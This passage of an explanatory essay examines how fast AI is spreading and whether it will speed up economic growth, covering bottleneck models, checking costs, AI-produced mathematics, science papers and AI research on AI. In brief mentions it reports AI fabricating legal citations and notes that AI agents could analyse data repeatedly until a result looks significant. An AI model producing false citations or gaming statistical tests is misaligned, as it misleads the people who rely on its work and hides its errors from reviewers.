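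Computers spread slowly too. About a quarter of American workers used one at work in 1984 and about half in 1997, a speed of about 0.08. The share of workers using generative AI has risen from 28 to 39 percent in under two years, so by this measure it is spreading more than three times as fast. Adam Blandin, who co-authored the survey, says in The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* that generative AI is also less concentrated in particular jobs than computers were.

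Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but newer technologies arrived sooner. This supports the idea that AI will spread faster than electricity did. It is weaker evidence about how deeply firms will adopt AI, because the delay measures only when a technology reaches a country.

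### Why AI could keep spreading quickly

AI has spread quickly because it runs on devices and networks that firms already have, and people can use it by typing or speaking, without special training, according to Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*. They note that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two, and that personal computers took about 20 years to get into most American homes. Firms also mostly rent AI from providers and pay as they go, according to the Duke and Federal Reserve economists whose article Patria.cz summarises in *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu*. A firm that rents can start small without having to wait for old equipment to wear out, the way factories with steam engines did.

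AI also improves while it spreads. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year, which is faster than factory motors improved around 1900. Griliches's evidence suggests that larger gains should bring faster adoption.

Workers also seem to learn from use. Bick and colleagues find that people with more experience use AI for more tasks, and that people whose work includes a task well suited to AI are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which each further use takes little. If so, the 45 percent of workers who already use it will apply it to more of their work even if nobody else starts using it. So far, though, the hours each user spends with it have grown very little.

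The most ambitious version of this argument is that AI will help firms to adopt AI. Appel and colleagues credit Korinek with the idea that AI could work out how to use the technology within a firm, as skilled workers did with earlier technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes the same view among people who expect rapid change, who consider today's data uninformative about systems able to overcome obstacles to their own deployment. They may be right, but this makes their prediction very hard to test before such systems exist.

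### What slows firms down

A lawyer can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, but her firm needs longer to hand its contract reviews over to AI. Appel and colleagues, whose employer benefits when firms adopt AI quickly, found that complex uses depend on giving the model the right background information. Some firms would first have to do expensive work on their data.

Firms name similar obstacles. Euro area firms that use little or no AI most often cite a lack of skills, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. Among small and medium-sized firms in the OECD that don't use generative AI, half say they lack the skills, according to CIOtrends. Workers can be reluctant too. In the European Central Bank's survey, more than 40 percent of workers who did not use AI said they didn't want to.

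Liability limits AI use in some exposed work. Bick and colleagues found that use is low in some work that involves care or safety, where someone has to answer for mistakes. They also found that clerical workers use AI less than the exposure ratings predict, possibly because of rules about confidential data. The ratings explain only between 7 and 44 percent of the differences in adoption between tasks, depending on the rating. A forecast that uses such ratings to estimate how much work is exposed to AI therefore can't assume that people will adopt it evenly across that work.

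Slow adoption may also be sensible. Yu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Lensman on technologies that could cause serious harm. If only some firms adopt such a technology at first, everyone can learn how dangerous it is with less harm done. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, it is best to adopt slowly at first and speed up only as people become more confident that the technology won't cause serious harm.

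The clearest obstacle in the data is firm size. In 2025, 52 percent of OECD firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 20 percent of all firms with ten or more, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). The gap between large firms and those with fewer than 50 employees grew from 23 percentage points in 2023 to 35 in 2025. Some widening is normal when adoption follows a logistic curve, because early adopters pull ahead before the others catch up. But the OECD expects the gap to last until 2030 unless governments help smaller firms. The gap affects output less than it affects the number of firms using AI, because large firms do a disproportionate share of the work.

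Computing power could also limit adoption. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, and that prices may keep rising for a while because producers can't keep up. Chatbots need little computing per user, so a shortage would probably not stop firms from trying AI. Agents that work for hours on their own need far more. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, spending per developer on one such tool rose twentyfold in nine months. If firms in other industries began to use AI that heavily, chip supply could hold back the deep adoption that the extreme scenario requires.

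## Whether tasks AI cannot do hold back the whole economy

Even if firms adopted AI at record speed, it still couldn't do some of the work that other work depends on. AI can draft a building permit in seconds, but the house still needs an electrician. How much such tasks limit the economy depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, and a standard formula gives the ceiling on output for any value of that elasticity.

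### If half of all tasks became free

Suppose half of all spending goes on tasks that AI will take over and half on tasks that it can't do. Call the prices of the two groups a and b, and set both at 1 to begin with. With σ (sigma) as the elasticity of substitution, the cost of producing one unit of output is:

cost = (0.5 × a^(1 − σ) + 0.5 × b^(1 − σ))^(1/(1 − σ))

If AI makes the first group free, a falls to 0 and b stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, the cost is (0 + 0.5)², or 0.25, so the same workers and machines can produce four times as much. If σ is 0, meaning the economy needs the two groups in fixed proportions, the cost is 0.5 and output doubles. If σ is 2, the cost is 1/(0.5/a + 0.5/b), which approaches zero as a does, so output has no ceiling. The same is true whenever σ is 1 or more.

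The calculation assumes that labour and capital are fixed, that AI costs nothing to run, and that it never learns to do the other half of the tasks. It also assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well. If nobody could move, output would only double with an elasticity of 0.5, and with fixed proportions it would not rise at all, because the extra work done by AI would be useless without more of the other work.

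The table shows the ceiling as a multiple of current output.

| Elasticity | A third of spending free, people move | Half free, people move | A third free, nobody moves | Half free, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 3.9 | 10 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

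### The Baumol effect

The Baumol effect, which William Baumol described in the 1960s, is the shift of spending towards the tasks that improve least. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of an economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster, the economy may only double in size. That result fits an economy that uses essays and buildings in fixed proportions and initially splits spending evenly between them. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output would rise 3.3-fold, and writing's share of spending would fall from 50 to 9 percent.

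The effect also slows growth over time. If productivity grows by 10 percent a year in half of the economy and not at all in the other half, total growth starts at 5 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5, the improving half's share of spending falls to 27 percent after 20 years, which reduces total growth to 2.7 percent. After 40 years, growth is 1.2 percent.

Something like this has happened in the United States, where televisions and food became cheap while healthcare and education took a growing share of people's incomes. In *Sectoral Determinants of Aggregate Productivity Growth*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond brief, Sarte and Taylor (2025) blame weak overall productivity growth on the rising share of services, where productivity has grown slowly. They expect little or no help from AI.

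That may be too pessimistic, because AI helps most with office work, which makes up much of the service sector. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) projected gains for 65 US industries and, as in their earlier estimates, found the largest in knowledge-intensive services. Unlike tractors and factory robots, AI could therefore speed up some of the sectors that have held growth back, though nursing and construction would still lag.

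In one model, AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. The Baumol effect could reduce that gain, but only slightly if buyers readily switch to products that become cheaper, or if workers and capital can move freely between industries.

Both conditions also reduce the damage in the table above, but the study covers much smaller changes. A gain of about 9 percent over ten years hardly shifts spending between sectors, so bottlenecks are unlikely to form. The *Supplemental Appendix* by Filippucci, Gal and Schief reports an average gain of 37 percent on the tasks where people use AI, which is far from making those tasks free. The result therefore gives good support for using the simple formula to forecast modest or large gains, but little evidence about transformative growth. The assumption that workers can move freely between sectors is also generous for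 a single decade, since few accountants will retrain as nurses.

### What seventy years of automation show

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how much such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, have mattered in the past. In their model, people or machines can do each task, firms use whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

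When a machine first becomes cheap enough to replace a worker, the switch saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving quickly and the worker would not have. For example, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than a graduate was in 1950.

They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in American private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Combining this with official productivity data, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

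They then calculate what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while their existing machines kept improving at the same speed. At least 87 percent of TFP growth since then would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and spending on those tasks would have shrunk to almost nothing.

The language model's estimates are too weak to support so precise a number. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate the model reported, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 to 0.1 points a year, and most of the result disappears. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the estimates vary.

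### How long the delay could last

Jones and Tonetti begin their look ahead with a simple case in which nothing changes except that AI makes some work free, so the programmers and lawyers whose work it does produce nothing new. Software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP, so making it free would raise GDP by about 2 percent if the elasticity were 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if it were 0.3. Cognitive work makes up about a third of GDP, and making all of it free would add about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. If the displaced workers could all move to other tasks, that gain would be 78 percent.

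The full model adds investment and research, and automation speeds up both. In one version, machines everywhere keep improving as they have since 1950. Growth in income per person starts at 2 percent a year and reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would be without the acceleration. In the other version, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

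Whether there are tasks AI can never do makes almost no difference for a long time. In the slower version, an economy in which machines eventually do everything looks the same for 75 years as one in which people keep 3 percent of tasks forever. After that, growth explodes in the first economy and eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year in the second. The 75-year figure comes from *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

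The dates are tentative. Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary. Its March draft has growth of nearly 10 percent by 2040 in the fast version, while Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a critical blog post from July, cites 13 percent. The fast version also begins in 2020 with growth at about twice the normal American rate, so it already departs from what happened.

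Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that the tasks computers cannot do hold back growth. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but people are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert matrices quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones thinks it is distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but only after it has taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

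He adds that weak links could make AI's risks arrive sooner even as they delay its benefits. Breaking one link breaks the whole chain, so someone with an AI that is superhuman at writing software could attack the financial system or a virology lab long before that AI had made the economy much richer.

*Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay it discusses, suggests that the inventions of the past 150 years may have been needed just to keep growth at 2 percent. AI might then continue that pattern. The post also reports from the essay that replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19 percent. But 19 percent is the gain from replacing a third of inputs, as in Jones and Tonetti's calculation, and replacing half would give about 35 percent.

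### How large is the elasticity?

The case for slow growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks being well below one. Nobody has measured this for all the tasks in an economy, so Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues (2022) review many studies and find an average of 0.3, Young (2025) finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) find 0.5 to 0.7.

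These estimates should be higher than the elasticity between tasks. When wages rise, firms can buy more from sectors that use little labour and hand some tasks over to machines, and the estimates include both responses. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat the estimates as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

Computers' share of income provides a separate check on the elasticity. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have risen as computing became cheaper. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This is good evidence that the elasticity is below one, especially because firms were using computers for more tasks throughout.

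Elasticities above one are rare in this literature, but some products have them, such as the factory goods that replaced handmade ones. Over several decades, firms might also redesign their work to need less of whatever AI can't do, which would raise the elasticity. Existing estimates come from price changes much smaller than a third of all work becoming free, so we can't tell from them how far this would go.

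### Why Epoch thinks bottlenecks matter less

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of an economy in which AI gradually takes over people's tasks. Investment pays for more and better chips and for better algorithms, which let AI do a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another in this model too, and its standard setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

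World output may still grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of useful tasks. For growth above 30 percent a year, AI must be able to do 50 to 70 percent of them. Epoch AI concludes that Baumol effects, in which the tasks AI cannot do hold back overall growth, are overrated.

The ceilings in the table help explain how this can happen. With an elasticity of 0.6 and free movement, making 30 percent of tasks free would raise output at most about 2.5-fold. If that took five years, output would grow by about 20 percent a year. A bottleneck limits how rich the economy can get before AI learns more tasks, but the economy may be far below that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly think that work kept human by regulation or customer preference is a relatively weak objection to explosive growth, because the temporary gains could still be massive.

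In GATE, those gains come quickly because investment is enormous. The model's optimal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 24 percent of world output and 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. The reasoning is that employers pay workers around $50 trillion a year worldwide, and whoever automated that work could capture much of the money.

Epoch AI's researchers tested the model by assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, that investors think AI may never automate more than 30 percent of tasks, and that workers can't move to different tasks at all. The first two assumptions together reduced AI investment to about 15 percent of world output, still far above the real figure. Even with all three, growth became explosive around the point of full automation.

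The researchers themselves say that the standard model's forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely to come true, and that they don't fully understand why its investment figures are so far from real ones. The model leaves out delays while firms adopt AI, separate treatment of robots, and companies with market power. Including these would probably slow growth. It also leaves out TFP growth and AI that rapidly improves its own software, which could speed growth up. The researchers recommend optimism with only moderate confidence.

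GATE is good evidence that an elasticity below one doesn't rule out very fast growth. It is much weaker evidence that such growth is coming, because the speed of growth in the model depends on investment that nobody has made.

Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much of the disagreement is about the speed of automation. When capital's share of income is stable, their equations give approximately:

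growth in output per person = improvement in people's own work + automation rate/(1 − σ)

The automation rate is the share of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. In private business it has averaged 1.7 percent, and people's own work improves by perhaps 0.5 percent a year. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 15 percent would require firms to automate about 10 percent of the remaining tasks every year. That is six times the historical rate and more than twice the 4.2 percent that Jones and Tonetti find in the computer industry. With GATE's elasticity of 0.6, firms would need to automate about 6 percent. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI takes over tasks at roughly 9 percent a year.

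Bayesian Investor also expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, partly because automation comes earlier in that forecast than in Jones's scenarios. The higher elasticity makes fast growth easier, but firms would still have to automate more than three times as fast as they have since 1950.

### Would researchers remove the bottlenecks?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Dominic Coey (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti treat all ideas as one stock that improves every task at once. He argues that in practice companies would direct their research at bottlenecks, because removing them is valuable. If a shortage of electricians were the only thing limiting a building boom, for example, a robot that could wire a house would be very valuable.

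Companies already had this incentive to improve slow sectors throughout the 70 years in Jones and Tonetti's data, and bottlenecks persisted. Some tasks also stay unautomated for reasons other than technology. The Gradient mentions that drivers on London's Underground earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. Coey's argument is strongest for tasks that are technically hard and that few people would mind machines taking over.

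He also suggests that the model include digital workers, which companies could build in any number. But machines in the model can already do a person's task completely, and firms can already buy more of them. Digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, which again means faster automation.

Coey also suggests letting AI speed up the work people still do, which would change the model more. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, so better machines never make a person faster at the tasks that remain. If an AI assistant helps an electrician find faults in half the time, it eases the bottleneck without replacing anyone. Coey doesn't build any of these features into a model, and he concedes that suggesting them is far easier than modeling them.

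### Checking as a new bottleneck

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that AI also adds a bottleneck of its own. He says computers and the internet mostly gave people faster calculation and access to information, and users could rely on the results. A spreadsheet may contain a number that someone typed in wrong, but it does the arithmetic correctly. AI writes text and code that can be wrong and still look right, so someone who knows the subject has to check it. Frey calls this extra work the verification tax.

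Suppose a report takes ten hours, eight for writing and two for checking. If AI does all the writing and checking still takes two hours, the same person can produce five times as many reports. If checking takes four hours because AI's mistakes are harder to spot, the person can produce only two and a half times as many. In spring 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency court motion with citations that AI had made up. The firm's own reviewers missed them, and the opposing lawyers found them.

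Frey expects the burden of checking AI's work to be small where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, as in customer service, and large in law, medicine and engineering. It should grow when AI agents can move money or delete a database, because a mistake can then do damage before anyone reviews it. Firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts could also end up without the experts they need to check the AI.

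Frey's evidence that checking can cancel the whole gain is METR's early trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. The later trial, with newer tools, gave weak evidence that AI sped them up. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a better test. Reviewing became a bottleneck there, as Frey would predict, but the company handed much of it to AI and kept producing more. Whether that removed the bottleneck depends on how many faults the AI reviewers missed.

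## Whether AI is already producing more new ideas

The need to check results also limits what AI adds to research. AI can help a scientist write more papers, but a paper adds to knowledge only if its result is right, and the result raises productivity only if someone uses it to make something better or cheaper. Growth models that include discovery measure ideas by the TFP growth they bring, but most of the evidence so far counts papers. Some of it counts results that survived checking, and almost none measures effects on productivity.

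### Mathematics

Mathematics has the clearest evidence that AI is producing more true results, because proofs can be checked without a laboratory and sometimes by computer. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on open problems from an unreleased model. The collection had 722 manuscripts about 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

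*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27 percent. The model tried about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6 percent. Each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000, far less than paying a mathematician for a year.

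About 42 percent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors, and within a day it withdrew three manuscripts because one had a sign error and the other two relied on it. It also revised 14 more, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research at this level. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to have errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

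Even with a Lean proof, a person has to check that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians were asking about. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed this for the new results, according to Leech and colleagues. The worry is realistic, because OpenAI had published a proof in September whose Lean code did not match the written argument, as a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found. That proof was about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

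The 372 problems are also a biased sample. OpenAI hasn't published the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, and several mathematicians suspect the model came up with some of the 372 itself. If it did, it may have favoured problems it could solve.

Epoch AI avoided this problem by fixing its list in advance. Its test has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the ones that looked hardest and most interesting out of 652. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system has to prove a statement prepared by Epoch AI, writing the proof in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems this way in *FrontierMath Erdős*. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's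 flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, with many of the solutions in OpenAI's October release. Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Solving a quarter of the list in under three months is strong evidence that AI has sped up this kind of mathematics, though some of the 17 solutions did not have to meet Epoch AI's limits on time and money.

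There is no sign yet of an effect on growth. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation engineers use constantly to process sound and images. On a billion data points, the improvement in the formula would save less than a trillionth of the work. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, but that may take a while. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI rubbish, and that another mathematician could not follow the one about a favourite problem.

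Mathematics is also a small part of all research. If it made up 1 percent of research effort and AI made mathematicians ten times as productive, total research effort would effectively rise by 9 percent. With the long-run response that Korinek and colleagues use, the stock of ideas would be about 3 percent larger after several decades.

Some later results may matter sooner. On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain hard problems. The company says this reopens the question of how fast these problems could be solved, but that is still some way from a faster program that a firm could use. The same day, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang-Mills theory, a part of physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders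 cannot yet count the result as a finding.

### More papers, and many more errors

In other sciences, the evidence is mostly about the number of papers. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered about a 5 percent smaller range of topics and led to 22 percent less engagement between scientists. Hao and colleagues think AI draws researchers towards established fields with plenty of data.

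Scientists who were already productive and well funded may be more likely to use AI, so the study doesn't show that AI tripled anyone's output. Much of the study's data also predates ChatGPT.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals with part of this problem by following the same scientists over time. After they seemed to start writing with a language model, they posted 24 to 89 percent more preprints, depending on their field and background. They also cited a wider range of earlier work, which counts somewhat against the idea that AI narrows science. But the extra papers were harder to judge, because sophisticated writing, which used to be a sign of a good paper, became a sign of a weaker one among papers written with AI.

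David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a project in which AI agents write entire economics papers, using public data to estimate the effects of government policies. He and a colleague had an AI checker examine 1,000 of the papers, according to an article by The Economist in the Hindustan Times. The checker found errors in every paper and severe errors in 842, some of which were enough to invalidate the main result.

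The Economist then worked with Refine, a firm that checks research, to review 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. One in ten contained a grave error. The two checks used different methods, and those journals reject most of the papers they receive, so the comparison is weak evidence of how AI compares with an average economist.

If the checker was right, 158 of the AI papers had no severe error, which would still be a lot for one project. But a reader would have to check all 1,000 to find them. An AI agent can also analyse the same data in hundreds of ways until something looks statistically significant. Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres calculate that a paper by AI agents would need about 7,000 extra tests to guard against this, compared with 50 for a paper by a human. The project warns against basing policy on its papers.

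AI may also become better at finding these errors. Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI repeat the analysis of 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed, AI and the original researchers were at fault about equally often, and with better models more of the mistakes were the researchers'. AI's disadvantage in ideas may last longer. In one comparison, the Zurich project's papers fell short of published ones mostly in their ideas rather than in execution.

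### Drugs and materials

Drugs and materials designed with AI still have to be made and shown to work. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) followed drug candidates from biotechnology companies that specialise in AI. Between 80 and 90 percent succeeded in phase I trials, which mainly test safety, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase II trials, which test whether a drug works, about 40 percent succeeded, roughly the same as for drugs discovered without AI, though the sample was small.

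These results suggest that AI is better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at working out how to treat a disease. Fewer failures in phase I would still bring more drugs to patients from the same number of candidates, but each drug's trials would take as long as before.

The most promising case is Insilico Medicine's treatment for a lung disease. The company used AI to choose the biological target and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by about 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by about 20 in those on a placebo. Fewer than 20 patients received that dose, so the drug still needs larger trials.

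In materials science, AI has predicted far more than researchers have confirmed. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers reported that an AI system had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable enough to be worth making. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists who examined the list, found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

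A robotic laboratory in California had a similar problem. Its researchers reported in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, but Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data and concluded that none was new. Most were probably known materials whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the AI had predicted. Newer systems may do better, but chemists will still have to make each compound and measure what it does.

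### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, economists seemed to have the missing evidence that AI was already producing more new ideas. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 materials scientists, one randomly chosen group at a time. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and produced 17 percent more product innovations. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

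The paper seemed to trace AI's effect from new ideas to patents and then to products, using an experiment good enough to show causation. Newspapers reported it widely. Acemoglu and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, praised it.

In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials science questioned the paper, according to the Wall Street Journal. Acemoglu and Autor took the concerns to MIT, which reviewed the work. In May, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server and the journal considering the paper to withdraw it, and said the student was no longer at MIT. MIT did not publish the review, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong.

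People had used the paper to argue that AI makes researchers more productive and so speeds up growth across the economy. In Korinek and colleagues' equation, a 44 percent rise in research effort would eventually make the stock of ideas about 14 percent larger. People who made this argument could present a number like 44 percent as a measurement, but now they have to assume it again.

The paper's withdrawal matters less for the growth models. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek made their argument in 2023, before the paper existed, and Erdil and Besiroglu take their estimate of the returns to research from Bloom and colleagues' historical data. Acemoglu's forecast leaves out scientific discovery. Because it was withdrawn, the study with the most convincing design provides no evidence for or against an effect of AI in laboratories.

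### The steps that AI doesn't speed up

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the bottleneck argument to research. If AI speeds up only some steps, adding more AI without adding human researchers helps less and less.

A hypothetical laboratory can test 50 compounds a year, of which 2 percent work, so it makes one discovery a year. AI then increases the number of candidate compounds from 500 to 5,000. If the laboratory can't tell which candidates are better, it still tests 50 and makes one discovery. If AI also ranks them well enough to double the success rate, the laboratory makes two discoveries, and the whole gain comes from choosing better candidates.

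Over time the laboratory could hire more people and buy more equipment, or AI could run some of the tests in simulation, as Besiroglu suggests. But simulations work best on problems scientists already understand well, and phase II trials fail so often because nobody can yet predict how a disease will respond.

Jones's argument also explains why AI's effects appeared first in mathematics. There, AI can suggest a proof and a computer can check it, so both steps get faster. People still have to choose worthwhile questions, confirm that the formal statement is the right one, and understand the answer.

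### AI research on AI

A speed-up would matter most in AI research, because better AI could help build its successors. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to judge who led the work. The share doesn't measure how fast the work went, and Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of AI development.

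Kirgis and colleagues (2026) provide an outside check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, two research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A second run on one of the questions, with an OpenAI model, had much the same outcome. This is a small sample, but it fits the evidence from economics, where AI was better at carrying out research than at deciding what research was worth doing.

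The table shows who measured what. Several of the laboratories' figures come from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and colleagues.

| Measure | Figure | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Under 1 percent in February 2026, 26 percent in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Gain in productivity from using Claude | About fourfold | Anthropic's staff, about themselves |
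| How often AI beat human researchers at research decisions | 50 percent for 2025 models, 64 percent in April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing spent on running AI for internal coding | Rose 100-fold in six months to July 2026 | OpenAI |
| Gain in the value of technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 times | METR survey, self-reported |
| Open-ended research projects | Both results rejected | Kirgis and colleagues |

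OpenAI's figure measures the company's spending on AI for coding, not the benefit, though the company would be unlikely to increase that spending so fast if it saw none.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether these gains are large enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or computers. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate from past trends that 1 percent more research effort makes AI algorithms about 1 percent more efficient, which adds 0.065 points to the index. Each extra point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent (1/0.065) to produce the next one.

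The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, as Anthropic's staff say, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. With METR's range of 1.4 to 2 times, the figure would be 2 to 4 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, but seems to be getting stronger.

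They call the calculation very rough, and different assumptions could reverse its result. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient every year, but a newer estimate they cite is ten times. With that number and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. The 9 percent is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last nine points, the rate would have reached even the original threshold of 15 percent. However, Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one part of research, because AI researchers with better ideas still have to wait for computers to test them. By one estimate they cite, 90 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on work other than final training runs, mostly experiments.

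Anthropic's finding rules out a large acceleration so far, but not the start of one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical paper, finds that improvements can start to compound well before anyone notices faster progress. Progress can also be rapid without any compounding, for example when companies keep buying more computers.

Even a real acceleration might be limited to work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow gains in software, games and mathematics to come before broad ones. AI could then solve old mathematical puzzles and find better training methods while progress stayed slow in fields where results are harder to check. The effect on economic growth would depend largely on how much other research AI could learn to do without a quick and reliable way to tell whether it was right.

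## What productivity statistics and forecasters say so far

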